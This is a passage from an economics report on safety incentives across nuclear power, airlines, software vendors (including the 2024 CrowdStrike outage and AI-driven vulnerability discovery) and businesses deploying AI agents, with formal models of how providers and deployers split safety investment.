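American reactors have a second group of inspectors, from the industry itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They check the equipment and watch how people run the plant. INPO grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public.

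*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) explains why the utilities invited one another to inspect them, which competitors do not usually do. Three Mile Island had shown them that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a stake in how the worst one was run. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so a company could teach another how to refuel a reactor faster without losing customers.

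Chief executives see how their plants' grades compare with everyone else's, and the utilities' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. But Rees argues that INPO also relies on backing from the government regulator. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism had little effect for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment, and its top executives left the next year.

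INPO inspected both sold and unsold reactors, so Hausman's comparison of the two cannot show how much INPO's inspections contributed to safety. But the new owners did enter the market under two sets of inspectors.

### Cost-cutting at Northeast Utilities

Those inspectors did not prevent a long decline at Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004), Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue that the company's managers held down spending on the reactors to prepare for competition, and accepted a growing risk of long shutdowns. For several years the policy seemed to work, because costs stayed low while the plant kept running.

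By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not let them restart until the company had dealt with a long list of problems. One reactor stayed closed for more than two years, another stayed closed for about three, and the third never reopened.

Millstone shows that managers who expect competition may cut spending too deeply, even when a shutdown would cost far more than the cuts save. They may misjudge the risk, or expect to leave their jobs before a shutdown happens. Because Northeast Utilities' prices were still regulated at the time, the case is not evidence that reactors became less safe under owners who sold power at market prices.

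The timing also depended on the regulator. Davis and Wolfram connect the long outages of the late 1990s with a new oversight programme under Shirley Jackson, who became the commission's chair in 1995. Her inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors. If they had been less determined, Northeast Utilities might have saved money for longer, and its policy would have looked better.

British nuclear companies also cut staff after the government reorganised and privatised much of their industry in the 1990s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) reports that British inspectors worried about heavy use of contractors and the loss of experienced people. The inspectors responded with a new licence condition and began requiring companies to get approval before making large organisational changes that could affect safety.

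### Airline safety after 1978

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended this control of fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety.

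Flying continued to become safer after deregulation. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that large jet airlines had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, so this drop doesn't show whether deregulation slowed the improvement. In the research review *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) extended the 1955–77 trend and found that later accident rates stayed close to it. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to rule out chance.

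People most expected airlines to cut corners on maintenance. In a 1980s survey by the pilots' union, members reported more postponed repairs and some pressure to fly with equipment out of order. According to the machinists' union, maintenance fell from 8.85% of airlines' budgets to 7.6% between 1980 and 1984.

Yet at the established airlines, the rate per departure of accidents that began with equipment failure was 71% lower in 1979–85 than in the years before deregulation, and the rate for all accidents was 54% lower. Rose also describes a study by Kennet of the full maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines left more time between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

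One possible explanation is that airlines had been doing more maintenance than they needed to. Under the old system they could not compete on price, so they competed on service and had less reason to look for savings. Some maintenance may also do harm, because each overhaul gives a mechanic another chance to make a mistake. A fall in spending on reliability is therefore weak evidence of underinvestment unless failures also rise.

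In 1986–88, however, the rate of accidents from equipment failure was about 50% higher than in 1979–85, and the rate from pilot error was about twice as high, although both were still below their levels before deregulation. Air travel had grown quickly, and airlines were hiring less experienced pilots. In 1983, 1% of major airlines' new pilots had fewer than 2,000 hours of flight time. By 1986, 13% did.

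The evidence on new airlines is mixed. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and about 1 in 870,000 on new jet airlines. But the second figure rests on three fatal accidents, at three of the 19 new airlines, and one of those three airlines had flown charters for years. Studies that counted all accidents generally found new airlines no worse than old ones. The US General Accounting Office later found, however, that new airlines had 0.60 total accidents per 100,000 departures from 1990 to 1994, compared with 0.36 at established ones. Problems tended to start after an airline's first year, perhaps because some airlines added planes faster than they could manage them.

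Lower fares may also have reduced road deaths, because they led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous over the same distance. One estimate is that this prevented about 1,700 deaths a year. Rose considers that implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the claimed shift from driving to flying would have saved more than 300 lives a year.

### Accidents at less profitable airlines

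An industry's average can hide a problem at its weaker firms. In an earlier paper, *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether airlines have more accidents when they earn less.

Her model multiplies an airline's departures by an accident rate that depends on its profits, the length of its flights, its experience and other conditions. She measures profits by the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue), because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin was associated with a 7.4% fall in the accident rate. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

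The link between profits and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, so it is unlikely to arise just because well-run airlines do better at both.

Rose also divided the airlines by size. The table shows what her estimates imply for a five-percentage-point increase in operating margin. Incidents are hazardous events that do not cause serious injury or major damage.

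| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% fewer | About 20% fewer |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 10–12% fewer |
| Large | 3% fewer, which could be chance | About 4% more |

The accident figures are too imprecise to prove that size matters, but the incident figures show a clear difference between small and large airlines. However, airlines report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them. The "small" airlines were also among the larger ones in the country, because Rose had no reliable financial data for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes.

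Low profits could make an airline less safe in several ways. An airline that cannot borrow may put off training or new equipment. One close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from a crash, which is the judgment-proof problem again. An airline with poor prospects gains less from a good reputation. Rose's data cannot separate these explanations. Other researchers found little connection between changes in an airline's profits and its maintenance spending, so if low profits do reduce safety, they may do so through something else, such as training or staff experience.

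Eastern Airlines shows that a struggling airline might break maintenance rules. The FAA fined it $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986. Prosecutors later charged supervisors and other employees with falsifying maintenance records and letting improperly maintained planes carry passengers, and in 1991 the airline admitted some of the charges. Investigators traced no accident to these violations. Eastern's money problems and labour disputes began before deregulation, but the old system would probably have protected it. The Civil Aeronautics Board gave airlines in trouble priority for profitable routes and had never let one go bankrupt.

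Later research suggests that the link between profit and safety is not linear. In *Perils and Profits* (2013), Peter Madsen found that an airline's safety depends on how its profits compare with its target. If so, an airline may take more risk even when it is not near bankruptcy, and a regulator that watches only the financially weakest airlines could miss some of the danger.

Competition can therefore make some firms less safe by making them poorer, even while the industry as a whole becomes safer. Rose suggests that the FAA could use her result to decide where to send inspectors. She does not present it as a case against deregulation, because that would require knowing how much deregulation reduced profits and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before.

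### What a crash costs an airline

If passengers and investors punished unsafe airlines severely enough, inspectors would matter less. Economists have tried to measure this punishment from share prices just after a crash. A fall should reflect the profits investors expect the airline to lose.

Airlines' share prices fall fairly little after fatal accidents. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985, the airline's shares fell by about 1.5% in two days, or $12 million in 1990 dollars. In another study, of 34 crashes that investigators blamed on pilot error, the two-day fall was about 2.3%, or $31 million. Higher insurance premiums over the next five years, worth about $10 million, would explain a third to a half of the loss in that study.

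In Rose's sample, the average airline had about one fatal accident every six years. If each accident cost shareholders $12 million to $31 million, their expected loss would be roughly $2 million to $5 million a year, which is a modest reason to spend more on safety. This figure leaves out most of the direct cost of a crash, because airlines insure their planes and their liability to victims. Moses and Savage point out that insurers usually based premiums on the whole industry's record rather than each airline's, which would weaken the incentive further.

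After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, shares in the plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of their value in four days. The economist Andrew Chalk took this as a sign that market forces can make manufacturers invest in safety even if passengers know little about aircraft, since the direct customers are airlines, which know a great deal.

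Rose doubts that reputation explains the fall. The shares lost another 10% when the FAA grounded every American DC-10, and investors may have been worried about expensive orders from the regulator all along. The share price barely moved after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. A third of passengers booking in the first two weeks after that crash avoided the DC-10, but bookings returned to within 10% of normal in eight weeks.

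There is some evidence that passengers reacted more strongly to crashes after deregulation. Before it, a crash had almost no effect on an airline's traffic. Across 13 later accidents, airlines lost on average 10–15% of one month's traffic, which implies more than $100 million in lost revenue. But the sample is small, the estimate is imprecise, and the revenue loss is far larger than the loss in share value. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless airlines saved a great deal by carrying fewer passengers.

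### When the safety rules changed

Both industries always had a safety regulator, so their records don't show how competing firms would behave without a minimum standard. Those records may have improved because firms had good private incentives, or because inspectors stopped firms from acting on bad ones. Hausman's comparison cannot separate these explanations because the same federal rules covered every reactor.

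Competition can also change how much inspection an industry needs. Moses and Savage distinguish a fall in safety caused by the industry's new economics, such as small planes replacing jets on quiet routes, from one caused by the government failing to add inspectors and air traffic capacity as firms and flights multiply. They argue that the American government did not add enough. The FAA lost staff and money around the time of deregulation, and later found it had too few people for the extra work. Britain's nuclear inspectorate expected more work from privatisation and hired some staff in advance. The University of Wisconsin-Madison, whose researchers led the 2001 study, noted that the US nuclear regulator had also lost roughly 20% of its staff and budget in seven years.

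Commuter airlines come closest to a test of the safety rules themselves, because their rules became stricter just as competition arrived. In 1978 the FAA raised its requirements for commuter pilots, training and maintenance, and set minimum equipment lists for the first time. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds the new rules addressed.

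Aviation was also improving in other ways at the time, so the rules may not explain all of the gain in safety. From 1970 to 1980, commuter airlines in the Allegheny network, which flew in partnership with a large jet airline, matched the safety record of the jets, while commuter airlines as a whole had far more accidents. Small carriers could evidently have been much safer than most were, and many had not made the effort before the FAA required it.

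## Software makers and the cost of faulty or insecure code

Software for aircraft and medical devices has to pass safety checks, but most other software has never had an inspector like the Federal Aviation Administration. A company can sell a database or a security program without showing anyone how it tested the product. Its contracts also usually limit what it must pay if the product fails.

### How a contract moves the loss

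A typical business software licence disclaims most promises about quality, excludes indirect losses such as missed sales, and caps any other claim at roughly the fees the customer paid. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for a program whose failure would cost it $50 million. If the cap is one year's fees, the maker owes at most $1 million and the hospital bears at least $49 million. Patients whose operations the hospital cancels have no contract with the maker, and American courts rarely let outsiders recover purely financial losses from a careless company. The maker therefore has much less at stake than the hospital and its patients when it decides how much to test.

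Such caps can make sense because they leave the customer with some of the loss, which gives it a reason to prepare. The customer knows better than the maker what a failure would cost, and it can keep backups. A small software company also could not compensate all its customers at once, whatever its contract promised. A large customer can offer to pay more for a higher cap, but it can rarely see how well the maker tests its software, so it can't easily tell what the higher cap is worth. Third parties have no say in the terms.

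### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was under 1% of all Windows computers by Microsoft's count, but the crashed machines included some at hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres.

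At the time, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to wait. But the faulty update was one of the small files describing new attack techniques, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once because a delay would leave customers exposed to those attacks.

The crash happened because CrowdStrike had defined a new type of file with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them, as The Hacker News (2024) explained. Earlier files, including those used in CrowdStrike's tests, accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require something specific there, which caused Falcon to read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) also reports that the program for checking files before release was wrongly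 designed to expect all 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that the outage cost affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion. The estimate, by the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies and excludes Microsoft.

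CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). By comparison, airlines' shares typically fell only about 2% after a fatal crash. CrowdStrike therefore had a lot to lose even with its liability capped, and testing the file on a few machines first would have cost very little. The company seems more likely to have misjudged the risk than to have skipped this step to save money, especially since earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble.

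The damage to CrowdStrike's reputation did not last, however. The company offered customers extra products and flexible terms, and kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024. Its shares returned to their previous price within about four months. Replacing security software on thousands of machines is expensive, so a customer may stay with a supplier even after a severe failure.

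### The lawsuits and the repairs

Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage cost it about $500 million and forced it to cancel more than 7,000 flights. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta that the companies' contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Even a $9 million payment would cover less than 2% of the claimed loss.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October, alleging gross negligence among other things. It argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the file on a single computer. The allegation matters because courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap against a company that was grossly negligent. In May 2025 a state judge let Delta pursue most of its case, which was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft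 say Delta turned down their offers of help. If so, Delta could have prevented part of its loss.

Other plaintiffs have been less successful. A group of shareholders sued CrowdStrike, citing former employees who said that it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". A federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they had not shown an intent to defraud, though he allowed them to try to amend it. The same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrode their claims. The passengers have appealed. The act, which freed airlines to set their own fares, also blocks many state-law claims about airline service, and in this case it protected an airline's software supplier.

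Even with insurance, it remains unclear who pays. United Airlines claimed on its cyber policy, but its insurer argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

CrowdStrike quickly began releasing the small files in stages and let customers choose when to accept them. It also corrected the checking program and hired two outside firms to review its code and processes, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports. Microsoft then set something close to an external standard by requiring security companies in its Windows partner programme, since 2025, to test updates and release them gradually. Microsoft has a strong reason to enforce this, because customers see a Windows error screen whoever caused the crash.

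### How much of a loss it pays to prevent

The accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb offered a rule for security budgets in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They applied Shavell's model of care to a security breach. Spending z lowers the chance of a breach from v to S(z, v), and a breach would cost the firm L, so a firm that spends nothing has an expected loss of vL. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of functions S, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL.

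The limit is easiest to derive when each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = v·e^(−kz). The firm should spend until the last dollar saves one dollar, which happens at z = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by the expected loss, vL, gives the best spending as a share of that loss, ln(y)/y, where y = kvL is what the first dollar saves. This share peaks at 1/e, when y = e. If y is barely above 1, even the first dollar saves little more than it costs, so the firm should spend little. If y is very large, spending a small share of the expected loss removes nearly all of the risk.

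The invented firm from the start of this report fits the rule. It spends $1 million, or 25% of its expected loss of $4 million. If it had to count the whole harm, it would spend $5 million, or 14% of an expected loss of $36 million.

The 37% limit depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions but where the firm should spend up to 50%. With slightly looser conditions, the figure can approach 100%.

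A bigger problem in practice is that L covers only the firm's own loss, so a company could follow the rule and still spend far too little. Suppose a software maker has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5.4 billion outage and would bear $100 million of the cost itself. Its own expected loss is $2 million a year, so under the rule it should spend no more than about $0.7 million on prevention. Counting everyone's losses raises the expected loss to $108 million and the spending limit to about $40 million.

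### Competition, disclosure and the speed of repairs

Software differs from a reactor or an aircraft because the maker can repair every copy after selling it, at almost no cost per copy. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models how this affects quality. Writing a patch (a small update that corrects a flaw) costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a maker with a large market has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it later. This is not necessarily bad for customers, because they get the product sooner. In the model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

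Much then depends on how quickly the maker issues fixes. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, measured how long vendors took to patch flaws that several of them shared. Vendors patched about 52 days sooner on average when customers could compare them with a direct rival. They also patched about 24 days sooner because of the risk that another affected vendor would patch first and reveal the flaw to attackers. Vendors with larger sales also patched sooner, by about 2.5 days for every 10% more sales. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), used data from 2000 to 2003 and also found that both rivals and non-rivals speed up patches.

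Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found nearly the opposite for web browsers. Across 586 flaws from 2007 to 2016, browser makers patched about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Jo's model gives a possible reason. Browsers are free, so firms compete for users through quality, and each firm's share of users is proportional to its security. With n equal firms and no loyal users, each firm's security level is proportional to √(n−1)/n. This level is zero for a monopolist, highest with two firms, and 20% below that peak with five, because each firm has a smaller share of users to gain. A dominant firm with many loyal users also has less reason to invest in security.

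The two results are compatible, because a first rival may matter more than a fifth. Jo's result also depends heavily on one company, since 441 of the 586 flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

Software vendors seem to fix flaws much faster once the flaws are public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If an undisclosed flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

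Jo found that disclosure on a fixed deadline was associated with patches arriving about 50 days sooner. The deadlines may not explain all of that difference, because the research programmes did not always enforce them. If the programmes gave slow vendors extra time, late patches would have caused late disclosure.

Publishing working attack code is riskier. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing such code before a patch did not make companies hurry. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that attacks in those cases began an average of 98 days earlier. The best-supported approach is therefore the now-common practice of telling the vendor privately and setting a date for publication, often with a 90-day limit.

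### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

That practice developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks. In 2026, AI greatly reduced that effort. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public list of known flaws by November 9 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

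Large software companies have fixed many more flaws as a result. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July 2026, nearly five times as many as a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309 in July 2025. One July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in a similar update the year before. Google's staff had found 401 of the 433.

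Most of these flaws had presumably been in the code for some time. The companies may still have been investing enough, because finding the flaws by hand might have cost more than the harm they would have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. But the total number of exploited flaws is rising, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, by Google's count. Attackers also increasingly use AI to study a patch and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

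The gap between finding flaws and fixing them is clearest in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and inspect. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos model to search important software for flaws. The table compares the figures that *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted in May with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

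| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and projects patched about 100. The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Projects had received some of the reports only recently, which partly explains the low share.

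VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes, at 217. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which a project has released a patch, whether or not the project replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement for its products.

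### Who pays for repairs to free code

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects that large companies depend on. In the basic model, a volunteer bears almost none of the harm from a failure and earns nothing from preventing one. Competition and publicity push companies that could lose customers to act faster, but they don't give volunteers more time to work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its vulnerability reports, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

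Even a wrong report takes time to check. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine when VulnCheck wrote. Since October 26, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because it receives so many. Other projects have had better results. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

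In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for projects that ask for it. Its reports skip human review, which had been slowing Anthropic down. When outside testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version, they judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Unreviewed reports carry no 90-day deadline, which removes a proven source of pressure, but a deadline would achieve little where nobody has time to fix the flaws.

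An Anthropic fund keeps the scans free, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). The company has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers handle reports. The maintainers still have to check each finding and make the repair. If each of the 4,458 open reports took one working day, one person would need about twenty years to clear them. The companies that use the code would benefit most from the repairs, but each benefits no matter who pays, so each has a reason to let others pay.

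### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets minimum security standards for most software and connected devices sold there. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw that attackers are using within 24 hours of learning of it, and to give more detail within 72 hours. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027, when makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, set them up securely by default, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

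Most makers may assess their own products, but some sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with CrowdStrike's revenue in the year before its outage, about $3.1 billion, the maximum would be roughly $77 million. That is far less than the harm such a company can do, but a regulator can impose the fine before anything fails. Other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, cover compensation for victims.

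The act mostly exempts volunteers who do not sell their code. A company that builds open-source code into a product must check it with due care, tell the maintainers about any flaw it finds and share any fix it writes. The company is also responsible for the finished product, so from December 2027 a known flaw in an open-source component could keep that product off the European market. This gives companies a stronger reason to pay for repairs, though the act does not require them to pay maintainers.

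The act's main requirements have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how they affect spending. In 2022 the European Commission forecast that complying with the act would cost companies up to €29 billion and would reduce the cost of security incidents by €180–290 billion a year. The closest empirical evidence is in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, by Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, which found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. It also found that vendors were slower to fix flaws that make a system unavailable than flaws that expose or corrupt data.

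The act's effect will be hard to measure even after 2027. Many makers sell the same program everywhere, so American customers will often get the European improvements too, which makes them a poor comparison group. AI is also changing how many flaws companies find and fix, with or without the act.

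## Businesses that deploy AI agents built on another company's model

A company that wants AI to answer customers or write code rarely trains its own model and usually buys access to one from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work is called a deployer. Many deployers now use AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input.

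The deployer is usually the first to bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose the customer or pay a penalty, while the provider still collects its fee. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that businesses that use a model through a provider's API are explicitly responsible for safety. They may also lack some protections that the provider builds into its own apps.

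A business that deploys an AI agent can make it more reliable by training the underlying model further, limiting what the agent can access, or having a person check its work. It has more control than a hospital that buys a database program, which can do little about the quality of the code. The deployer and the model's developer can therefore both invest in the reliability of the same system, and each may hope that the other will do it.

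### How the provider and its customers divide the work

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells to several competing deployers. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. The provider and each deployer bargain separately over a fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

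Safety training here means collecting examples of good behaviour and training the model on them. Each unit that a deployer sells costs it

a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of effective safety data. The first term, a, is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, which falls as n grows. When β is 0.5, for example, a firm needs four times as much data to halve that extra cost. The formula follows the scaling laws that researchers have observed in machine learning, in which errors keep falling as data grows, but more and more slowly. Gordon and Loeb used the same form for security breaches.

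A deployer's own examples count in full because they match its business. The provider's examples match less closely, so N of them are worth only N^ρ of the deployer's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own, but they also help every other customer by the same amount.

Each deployer adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Suppose that point comes at 300 examples. If the provider's training is worth 100 examples, the deployer adds 200. If the provider's training is worth 150, the deployer adds only 150, and the product is no safer. The provider's extra work saves its customers money, but it makes their products safer only once the provider's training is worth more than 300 examples.

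### Why deployers may do more than the industry wants and the provider less

In Tsoy's model, competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The deployer gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not, because the customers have only moved from one firm to another.

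The size of this effect depends on the number of firms and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five firms, a similarity of 0.5 and a β of 1, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than their joint profit would justify.

That is not necessarily too much once customers are counted too. In the same example, the firms fall about 3% short of the level that would maximise the combined benefit to firms and their customers. When their products are more alike, with a similarity of 0.8, the firms exceed that level by about 9%. This benchmark leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which Tsoy covers in an appendix.

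More rivals can still make each product less safe. When five firms share a market instead of two, each sells less and so gains less from lowering its unit cost. At a similarity of 0.5, each firm aims for about 17% less safety data when there are five firms than when there are two. Jo's model of web browsers gave a similar result for a different reason.

A model provider may decline worthwhile safety work because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $6 million of safety work would save customers $10 million, leaving the provider and customers together $4 million better off. If bargaining lets the provider collect only half of those savings, it would earn $5 million in extra fees, $1 million less than the work costs, so it would not do the work.

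Customers could offer to pay the provider to make its model more reliable. If ten customers would each save $1 million, each could contribute $600,000 and come out ahead. But each negotiates alone, after the provider has already trained the model, and they all get the same model regardless of who contributes. Companies that rely on free open-source code leave one another to fix it for much the same reason.

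In Tsoy's formulas, a provider that captures half of the gain does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, if ρ is 0.5 and deployers still add some training of their own. Charging by use instead of by subscription reduces the provider's training further, because a fee on every use raises the cost of every sale. In the five-firm example, a deployer loses about $1.17 in profit for each dollar the provider receives, so the two sides agree on a lower fee and the provider does about 18% of the best amount instead of 25%.

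If a provider does too little safety training, but deployers add enough to reach their own target, products stay as safe but safety becomes more expensive. Products become less safe when the best level of provider training is higher than any deployer would aim for, which is more likely when many deployers share one AI model. Safety may also fall when deployers lack the skill to do the extra training, a problem the theoretical model leaves out because it assumes that a small travel agency can train an AI system as readily as a large one can.

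Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, safety stays the same. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and the two sides can write the deployer's share of the safety work into their contract. Additional liability increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and both sides may invest less.

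These results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. The main model assumes that deployers are alike and bear all the direct costs of accidents, and that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. It leaves out races between AI developers to release first.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the businesses that use AI, and not the model providers, could make products less safe than having no rule. A government might reasonably choose this approach because the risks depend on how the AI is used.

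Their simplest model has one provider and one deployer. The provider raises the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer can then raise it further. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in $4 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and that each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of units it adds. The table shows what happens under three rules.

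| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| The product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| The provider must reach 1.1 and the product 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | $3.19 million | $3.19 million |

The second rule lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8. The provider knows that the deployer must now reach 1.8 on its own or leave the market, so the provider does no safety work and keeps its half of the revenue. Because the deployer still makes a small profit, it stays in the market, but it does no more than the law requires. In this example, any requirement between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety.

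A safety requirement that applies to both companies raises safety and the profits of each. Each company was willing to do more if it could count on the other to do the same, and with the requirement, it can.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the provider does any work, so the provider can leave the work to its customer without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterwards, so a provider that did little gets a lower fee because its customer has higher costs and less profit to share.

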